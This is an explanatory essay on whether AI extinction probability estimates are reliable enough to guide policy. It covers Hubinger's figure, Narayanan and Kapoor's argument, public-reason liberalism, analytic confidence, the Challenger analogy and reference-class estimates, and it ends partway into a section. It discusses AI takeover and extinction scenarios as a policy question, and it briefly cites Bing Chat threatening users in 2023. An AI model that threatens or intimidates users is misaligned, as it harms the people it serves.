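# The case that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy

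## The probabilities in dispute and the argument against using them

An AI extinction probability is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by some date. AI researchers, company executives and specialist forecasters have published such figures for years, and in September 2026 the figures became front-page news. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of them is based on a sound method and that governments should not act on them. Defenders of the figures reply that anyone who fears or dismisses the danger already has a rough probability in mind, and that it is better to state it.

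### Hubinger's figure and the debate of September 2026

The public debate was set off by an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public on 8 September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger responded on X the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform the ablest humans.

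Hubinger's figure is more specific than most because it includes an outcome, the death of every human, and a deadline, roughly September 2036. But it is only a lower bound, so someone who believes the chance is 11% and someone who believes it is 60% could both agree with it. Hubinger also doesn't specify what governments and companies do in the meantime, so a reader cannot tell whether Hubinger assumed that present policy would continue or averaged over possible changes.

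Other well-known estimates leave more unspecified. They are informally called p(doom), meaning one person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. These wider outcomes are closer to what philosophers call existential risk, which covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", so it does not measure the same thing as Hubinger's. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, but added that anyone producing such a number is making a wild guess.

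Two newspapers misreported Hubinger's number. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed it to the "whistleblower" and moved the deadline forward to the next football World Cup, in 2030. The summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the timeframe as "this decade", although the article itself has the correct "within the next decade". The confusion probably came from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade but had given no percentage.

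The slip matters because the two time frames imply different risks. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the middle of 2030. A 10% chance by the middle of 2030 would mean nearly 25% over the full ten years.

Lawmakers were paying attention by then. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an account by Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came by, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz also cites a poll in which 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, a much weaker claim than Hubinger's.

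The figure's clearest effect was to draw attention, and it is harder to show that it changed any law. The L.A. Times lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and two California laws on independent auditing that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that same week. But Sanders had already written to the companies in August asking for a pause, and the California legislature had passed both bills before Hubinger posted.

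### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A percentage can express a frequency or a degree of belief. An insurer that puts a driver's chance of an accident this year at 5% is using a frequency, because it has counted about fifty accidents for every thousand similar drivers. When someone puts the chance that a friend will be late at 70%, the number expresses how confident they are and isn't based on a count. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief of this kind. One way to read it is that he is more confident that AI will kill everyone within ten years than he would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten on the first try.

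Percentages that express subjective confidence obey the same arithmetic as lottery odds and look the same in a headline, and much of the criticism in September 2026 concerned this resemblance. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, written by a political scientist, separates risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where no cases exist to build one from. On this view, people may put a percentage on extinction as long as everybody understands it as subjective confidence and doesn't read it like lottery odds. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* more bluntly compares the exchange of estimates among AI developers to a late-night student argument about things they have no framework for measuring.

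Lohn (2026) takes a milder position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, since there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, but argues that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

### The essay of July 2024 and its return

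Narayanan and Kapoor had made the fullest version of the criticism two years earlier, in their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Its subtitle refers to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They published it in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then called AI Snake Oil, and meant it as the first of a series on how policymakers should approach existential risk from AI.

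The essay's policy example is restrictions on open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall a model once it is released, and people worried about catastrophe wanted limits on such releases. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether a government could persuade the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. That summer California's legislature was also debating SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, which opponents said would discourage open releases. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The essay and the bill are linked by timing and subject, but Narayanan and Kapoor never mention the bill.

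They reposted the essay in autumn 2026, with "(still)" added to its title and a new preface above the old text; it was online by 5 October. They explained in the preface that they were reposting it because p(doom) rhetoric was now driving public discourse and policy attention to an unprecedented degree. They also wrote, in a single sentence, that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024, but they did not examine any newer estimate there to support this claim.

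The preface is milder than the 2024 subtitle. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, although they think the effect is misleading. They also do not expect safety advocates to stop talking in probabilities. They want the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, to know that no validated model or method produced these estimates.

### The argument in steps

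Narayanan and Kapoor do not number their premises. In order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is sound only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by a record of good judgement.
2. Induction fails for AI extinction, because no past cases resemble it closely enough.
3. Deduction fails, because nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the chance.
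4. A record of good judgement fails, because nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events of this kind.
5. A government that restricts people's freedom needs an estimate it can justify to them.
6. So AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy.

Induction estimates the probability of an event from how often it happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. A car insurer might use all the drivers in one city or, with more information, drivers of the same age with the same type of car. There is never one correct class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and treat the problem as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate might shift by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, they argue, the possible classes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether anyone will build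 superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction requires a reliable account of how an event would come about, but no past cases. In their example, Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching his suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and only the jewel's location is left to chance. The probability of an asteroid impact can be deduced in a similar way because physics governs the event. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

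The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate may still deserve trust if their earlier estimates turned out well. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them.

A forecaster could be well calibrated just by giving the long-run average every day, so researchers also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Suppose she believes rain is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her score is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49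 if it stays dry, which gives an expected score of 0.21 by her own belief. If she exaggerates to 90%, the scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected score rises to 0.25. Reporting less than 70% would also worsen her expected score.

Scores like these require many forecasts with known outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why good scores do not show that a forecast of extinction is reliable. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such a different event. Very rare events barely affect a score, so a forecaster could greatly overstate their probability and still score very well. A correct prediction of human extinction could never be scored, because no one would be alive to do it.

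The fifth premise is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. This premise is narrower than the conclusion because it concerns coercive and costly measures. The 2024 essay itself relaxes the demand for lower-stakes ones, such as preparing for economic disruption. Taken strictly, the six steps show that an AI extinction probability cannot justify a ban or a restriction, but they don't settle whether an official may let one influence a research budget.

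The argument also depends heavily on its first premise, which sets the standard at convincing a sceptic. That is more than a government usually asks of an adviser. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat judgement as dependent on induction and deduction, because they think a hunch must draw on past cases or on some theory, even if the forecaster cannot say which. Once induction and deduction have failed, in their view, judgement has no basis either.

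### Why the size of the error matters

Mistaking a 0.01% chance of extinction for a 1% chance matters when a minister calculates the expected value of a choice, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this method, a 10% chance of losing £1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of £100. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction counts as 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance as 800,000. The first figure could support almost any precaution, including a halt to AI development. If the calculation also includes all the people who might otherwise live in the future, even a minute probability outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the faintest chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

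Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that most officials calculate with these probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times smaller. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. They would prefer experts to state the fear directly, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk for doing so, although they strongly disagree with it.

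### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

The essay's argument is narrow, so many of the criticisms one might expect don't apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their objection empirical. They argue that these particular estimates lack support, which could in theory change, and they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They also accept AI extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They are not hostile to forecasters either. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project of the Forecasting Research Institute, and in the 2026 preface he calls it extremely valuable.

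They also want more forecasting of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or effects on jobs, because these happen often enough to show who is good at predicting them. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance of machines reaching parity with human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought a policymaker could learn very little from that.

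They reject restrictions on AI development but favour government measures that would help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. Their follow-up to the repost, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, argues that societies badly underinvest in protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and credits the AI safety community with being right about catastrophic risks of that sort.

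The same follow-up describes warnings of extinction from AI as sincere but wrong. The 2024 argument does not establish this separate claim, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody has shown that it is low.

### Later critics and defenders

Others have since joined both sides. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford asks what such forecasts are meant to achieve and questions whether exchanging them is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long argued about environmental catastrophe, urges readers to examine how disaster could actually happen and what assumptions lie behind seemingly precise claims.

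Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had argued before the essay appeared that it is legitimate to assign probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor list his defence as further reading and largely accept it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives his own expectations about AI as percentages. The most direct reply to the essay came from Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that probabilities let people say what they expect more exactly than words do, reason about events without a clear reference class, and find out later who was right. She adds that Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions too. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she would like to know by how much.

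## What it takes for a probability to be good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI extinction probabilities unreliable. This can mean that the probabilities are far from the truth, that nobody can check them, or that an official who acts on them can't justify them to the people burdened by the resulting policy.

### Wrong, uncheckable or unjustifiable

A number can fail in one of these ways but not the others. A guess at the number of coins in a sealed jar may be almost exactly right, even if nobody can open the jar to check. A secret formula for predicting which prisoners will reoffend may have an excellent record, but a judge who uses it to lengthen a sentence cannot tell the prisoner why.

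"Far from the truth" needs explaining for an event that can happen only once, because we can only observe whether it happens. One answer is to compare the forecaster's probability with the one that the available evidence best supports. But according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and survival 90% meets that requirement, and so does someone who gives extinction one in a billion and survival the rest.

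Narayanan and Kapoor's premises support the three charges unevenly. The lack of past cases and of a tested theory means there is no good reason to expect any estimate to be right, but it does not show that any estimate is wrong. Their evidence of actual error is that forecasters' estimates of the same outcome can differ by a factor of a hundred. Many of those estimates must be badly wrong, though nobody can tell which. The premise that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at such predictions supports the charge that the numbers are uncheckable. The premise about restricting freedom supports the charge that they are unjustifiable. It relies on all the others, because an official cannot justify an estimate to the public if the forecaster had no past cases, theory or record to support it.

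This last charge is the most important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A badly wrong number would mislead anyone who used it, yet they object only to its use in public policy, which makes most sense if their main concern is what a government can justify.

### Where the legitimacy premise comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state may not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people could reject. They give no source, but the idea belongs to public-reason liberalism, whose best-known statement is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls argued that when citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. A law that banned eating pork because God forbids it would fail this test,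 since a reasonable citizen can reject the theology.

Rawls was mainly concerned with disputed values, but he also addressed disputed facts. He wanted citizens who argue about fundamental political questions to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. A 10% chance of extinction from AI is not such a finding, so on this point Rawls supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

Rawls also limited the requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, which weakens their case. He thought most legislation, including laws against pollution, fell outside it. A safety rule for AI developers looks more like a pollution law than a change to freedom of worship. Rawls also counted complex and conflicting evidence among the ordinary reasons reasonable people disagree, and legislatures regularly vote on questions where the evidence is complex and conflicting.

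Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) sharpens the distinction between values and facts by separating two kinds of disagreement. In the first, people share no premises, as when a believer and an atheist argue about sin. In the second, they share the relevant values but draw different conclusions from them. Quong thinks the state may act in the second case, because each side gives reasons that the other recognises as the right kind. Most of the dispute about AI extinction seems to be of this second kind, since both sides want humanity to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the two sides also need common standards of evidence, which a number produced without a method does not meet.

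Their premise is a stronger objection to the argument that the loss of all future lives makes extinction worse than anything else, because a reasonable citizen can reject that valuation. A government that based a ban on that argument would rely on a disputed value as well as a disputed probability.

### Probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies have long briefed leaders on uncertain threats, and their experience shows that a probability alone leaves out how well founded the estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018), which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as further reading, separates the probability that a statement is true from the analyst's confidence that her estimate has a sound basis. It divides that confidence into three dimensions.

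The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how far a judgement rests on knowledge of the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. An analyst with careful polling that shows a tied race might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning, and so might an analyst who hasn't looked at the race. The two estimates count the same in standard decision theory. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the estimates differ ethically, because many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete grounds.

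In 2007, for example, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. But he had low confidence in this judgement because his analysts had found none of the programme's other parts. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack.

The second dimension is the range of reasonable opinion. The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A wide range doesn't always mean poor evidence. Climate scientists' detailed simulations, for example,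 still give different results depending on the model.

The third dimension, responsiveness to new information, is how much the estimate could change with further work in the time available. Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound in autumn 2010. By the following spring his officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of delay increased the chance that the occupants would leave. The evidence was still inconclusive, but he no longer had a reason to wait. Bush had a reason to wait on the Syrian reactor, which was years from producing material for a weapon.

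Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions by surveying 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. One scenario described a proposed raid to rescue hostages. The researchers set the chance that the hostages were in the building at either 60% or 75%, and separately varied the quality of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. Each of these last three factors separately affected how the officials judged the decisions. But officials can respond to these distinctions and still estimate probabilities badly. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were heavily overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

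Lohn shows that a single probability of AI catastrophe can hide how little the forecaster knows. He splits a forecaster's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. One forecaster might divide her view into 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and another into 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both would report a probability of 25%, because in each case the certainty that it will happen is a quarter of the total certainty, even though the first claims to know everything relevant and the second admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

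According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI extinction estimates do badly on evidence and on the range of reasonable opinion. Both judgements seem right, but they don't show that the risk is small, since Hayden was nearly certain even though his confidence was low. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the third dimension, which is how much new evidence could change the estimate, and their views on it are hard to reconcile. They argue elsewhere in the essay that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. If so, a government gains nothing by waiting for a better estimate, and its position is like Obama's in the spring of 2011. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, which assumes that governments can learn more. In that case, waiting is sensible if the danger is still years away, as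 it was at al-Kibar. Forecasters also disagree about how far away the danger is.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might put the risk too high. In a footnote they acknowledge that forecasters might also put it too low, but they leave those reasons aside because, they argue, advocates use high estimates to call for restrictions and so must justify them. They would want low estimates examined just as closely if someone used them to demand restrictions. The philosopher Gerald Gaus's version of public reason includes a similar presumption that whoever wants to interfere with another person's freedom must justify doing so.

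Kapoor and Narayanan later argued that this burden of proof should vary with the measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say a measure needs a stronger case if it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to stop a model's release would therefore need a much stronger case than an ordinary law requiring companies to publish safety tests.

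In a comment on the original essay, Aryeh Englander replied that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions too. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

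The claim that restrictions would increase existential risk is itself a forecast, and Englander is right that it needs the same support as any other. His reply is less effective against the burden of proof, because that rule is meant for cases where neither side can prove its point. A court can acquit a defendant without establishing that he is innocent, and a government can likewise decline to restrict AI without knowing that it is safe.

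Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability. A government needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and it cannot learn that from a single probability. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

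The burden also looks different to people who did not choose the risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views on X. His complaint resembles the legitimacy premise, except that the companies, rather than the state, owe a reason to the people they endanger. Public-reason liberals usually demand reasons from the state because it can force people to obey. But liberals have also long allowed the state to stop people from endangering others, so a government that leaves the companies alone must defend that decision too.

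This reply supports asking companies to explain why they think their next model is safe. A company can hardly call that request unreasonable when its own head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%. But the reply does not make Hubinger's figure more reliable, and a sceptic can still reject the figure as grounds for a ban.

### The Challenger launch

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

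His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that the forecast cold made it too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials reacted with dismay. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

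Simple arithmetic supports Price's principle. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L has positive expected value whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L, so the larger the loss, the smaller the probability needed. Suppose a delay is just worth its cost when it removes a 1 in 100 chance of seven deaths. Counting only lives, a delay with the same cost would be worthwhile if it removed about a 1 in 110 billion chance of eight billion deaths.

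A threshold that low would justify precautions against almost anything. Philosophers call this objection Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that it has force in general but says it does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a rough ceiling on acceptable risk. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher. But this answer relies on probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Price would defer to the experts who raise the alarm, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has expertise in this question.

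Price also denies that the engineers had "objective" probabilities that AI researchers lack. He notes that nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle, so the difference is one of degree. It is still a large difference, because Boisjoly's team had worked on the part they were worried about, had data on it, and could name the conditions in which it would fail. A delay would also have been easier to justify, since NASA was choosing whether to launch its own spacecraft and waiting for warmer weather would have restricted nobody's freedom. The closest parallel in AI is a company deciding whether to release its own model, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to using forecasts for that.

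The two sides ultimately disagree about which mistake is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors examine many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Like a court, Narayanan and Kapoor want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. Price thinks warnings about AI should be investigated as doctors investigate chest pain, even if many turn out to be false alarms.

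Both can be right about different decisions, because a government can justify funding research on much weaker grounds than closing a laboratory. Price's low bar is for taking a risk seriously, and he does not use it to argue for a ban. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) similarly concludes that uncertainty with such high stakes calls for caution and research.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

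Demanding strong evidence can also prevent anyone from collecting it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make this criticism of a loose group of researchers and politicians who want a high standard of proof for major AI regulation. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and a 2024 article by Narayanan and sixteen other researchers.

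Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a dangerous system may have a good record until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors, not including Narayanan, had business interests in AI.

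Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list fifteen measures that would produce more evidence, including government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

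Narayanan and Kapoor could best reply by accepting most of this. None of the fifteen measures requires anyone to believe an extinction probability, and a register of models could be useful whether the chance of extinction is 10% or close to zero. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who consider AI more dangerous than they do. Casper and colleagues, for their part, concede that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation.

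The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because the tobacco industry was resisting evidence that already existed, and no comparable evidence exists for AI extinction. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. There are also historical examples that count against restricting a technology because of a feared harm. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

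Neither side says how much evidence would be enough for a substantive restriction. Casper and colleagues expect strong enough information from process regulation to persuade policymakers, while Narayanan and Kapoor leave policymakers to set a threshold they are comfortable with.

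## Estimates from past cases and the missing reference class

Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they are based on how often similar events have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that nobody can make a reliable inductive estimate of AI extinction risk.

### How an insurer estimates a risk

Suppose an actuary wants to know the chance that a new customer, a 22-year-old who drives a sports car, will have an accident this year. She starts with all 200,000 drivers in his city. Last year 10,000 of them had an accident, so her first estimate is 5%. She then looks only at the 20,000 drivers under 25, of whom 1,600 had an accident, and raises the estimate to 8%. Of the 500 young drivers with sports cars, 60 had an accident, which gives 12%.

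At each step the remaining drivers are more like the customer, but there are fewer of them. Chance alone could put the first figure off by about a tenth of a percentage point and the last by about three points. If she also matched the customer's street, employer and eyesight, she might have four drivers left, none of whom had an accident, and her estimate would be zero. In practice she stops at a group similar enough to be relevant and large enough to give a stable estimate, and she can check her choice against next year's claims.

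### One case in many classes

The customer belongs to all of these groups at once, and each has a different accident rate. The rates alone don't show which one to use. This is the reference class problem, and it arises for any case, since each belongs to many classes and an event can have a different frequency in each class.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2018) asks how likely a man called Sam is to die within twelve months. A forecaster can compare Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which characteristics she picks, and she may have to ignore other things she knows about him. Adding every known detail doesn't solve the problem, because eventually no one else matches Sam and she has no group to compare him with.

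The competing classes can also be completely different. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. A forecaster could use the share of Karl's other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. If Karl fails one exam in ten and four students in ten fail statistics, the forecaster gets 10% or 40%, and both figures rest on sound data. Neither figure reflects both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam.

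Dawid also explains that a forecaster may use a group's frequency as one person's risk only when she knows nothing that would make her treat that person differently from the rest of the group. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. An actuary who knows only a customer's age and car can do this, but a doctor who has seen Sam's scans cannot treat him as an average man of his age. Dawid doubts that anyone can define individual risk in a fully satisfactory way, but he considers frequencies among similar people extremely helpful in practice. The reference class problem is therefore no reason to give up on induction, but it becomes serious when the forecaster knows a lot that separates the new case from the old ones, as she does with AI.

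### From coin tosses to extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how closely the process behind a new event resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are at one end, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next, and geopolitical events are further along.

Their geopolitical example comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In 2015 Greece seemed close to leaving the euro, which no country had done. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. He defends the same approach for the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

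Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these events may be as unusual as geopolitical events get, but they consider AI extinction far more unusual. A Greek exit would have involved governments, creditors and voters, as earlier crises did. Extinction from AI would probably involve machines that could outwit all of humanity, which nobody has ever dealt with.

Since they treat the difference as one of degree, they can't point to a place on the spectrum where induction suddenly stops working. They have to show that the estimates for AI are too rough for a particular use. A rough estimate is sometimes good enough. If the estimates from every plausible reference class fell between 1% and 10%, an official who would fund a precaution at a 0.1% chance of extinction wouldn't need to know which class was right. One way to test the premise is therefore to collect the proposed classes and see how much their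 estimates differ.

### Animals that met a more capable species

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used reference classes to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. He focused on AGI that surpasses humans, and his estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls these numbers priors, or starting points that a forecaster should adjust for other evidence, and he describes the work as rough and non-academic.

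The highest estimates come from what humans did to other animals. After humans spread across the world, 67% of the genera of megafauna (groups of closely related large animals, such as mammoths) died out. If AI affects humans as humans affected megafauna, the chance of extinction might be 67%. But humans are only one of four living genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the others. He therefore divides 67% by four to get the average for an intelligent newcomer, which is 16.8%. That is almost exactly 1 in 6, the top of his range, although he doesn't say which calculation the top of the range comes from.

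He could also divide by the number of primate genera, or count species in place of genera. The results in Freitas-Groff vary widely with these choices:

| Newcomer | Share of megafauna genera lost | Share of megafauna species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 67% | 50% |
| Average great ape | 16.8% | 6.25% |
| Average primate | 0.93% | 0.11% |

All six figures come from the same prehistoric losses, and the largest is about 600 times the smallest. The fossil record cannot show whether a superhuman AI is more like a human or an average primate. Palaeontologists still argue about how many of the losses were due to humans and how many to a changing climate.

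The record is a reason to think that the speed of a change matters, though it doesn't provide a starting probability for forecasts. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, the loss was 11% to 26%. Freitas-Groff compares this pattern to the worry that AI could become far more capable very quickly.

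### Inventions that people could have feared

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the industrial revolution, which forecasters use as a precedent for the economic changes AI might bring. It didn't cause an extinction, so it is a poor guide to the risk of one. Freitas-Groff uses a wider class, made up of inventions that a reasonable person could have feared would end humanity. To find them, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to that kind of catastrophe.

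None of them killed everyone, so the observed frequency is zero. Taken literally, that would make the next invention perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff avoids this by adding a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for someone with no other information. In this case it works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

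(0 + ½) ÷ (*n* + 1) = 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2).

The formula gives 5% for nine kinds of threatening invention. If he counts individual inventions instead, *n* rises to about 80 and the estimate falls to 0.6%.

### Why "it has never happened" supports no particular number

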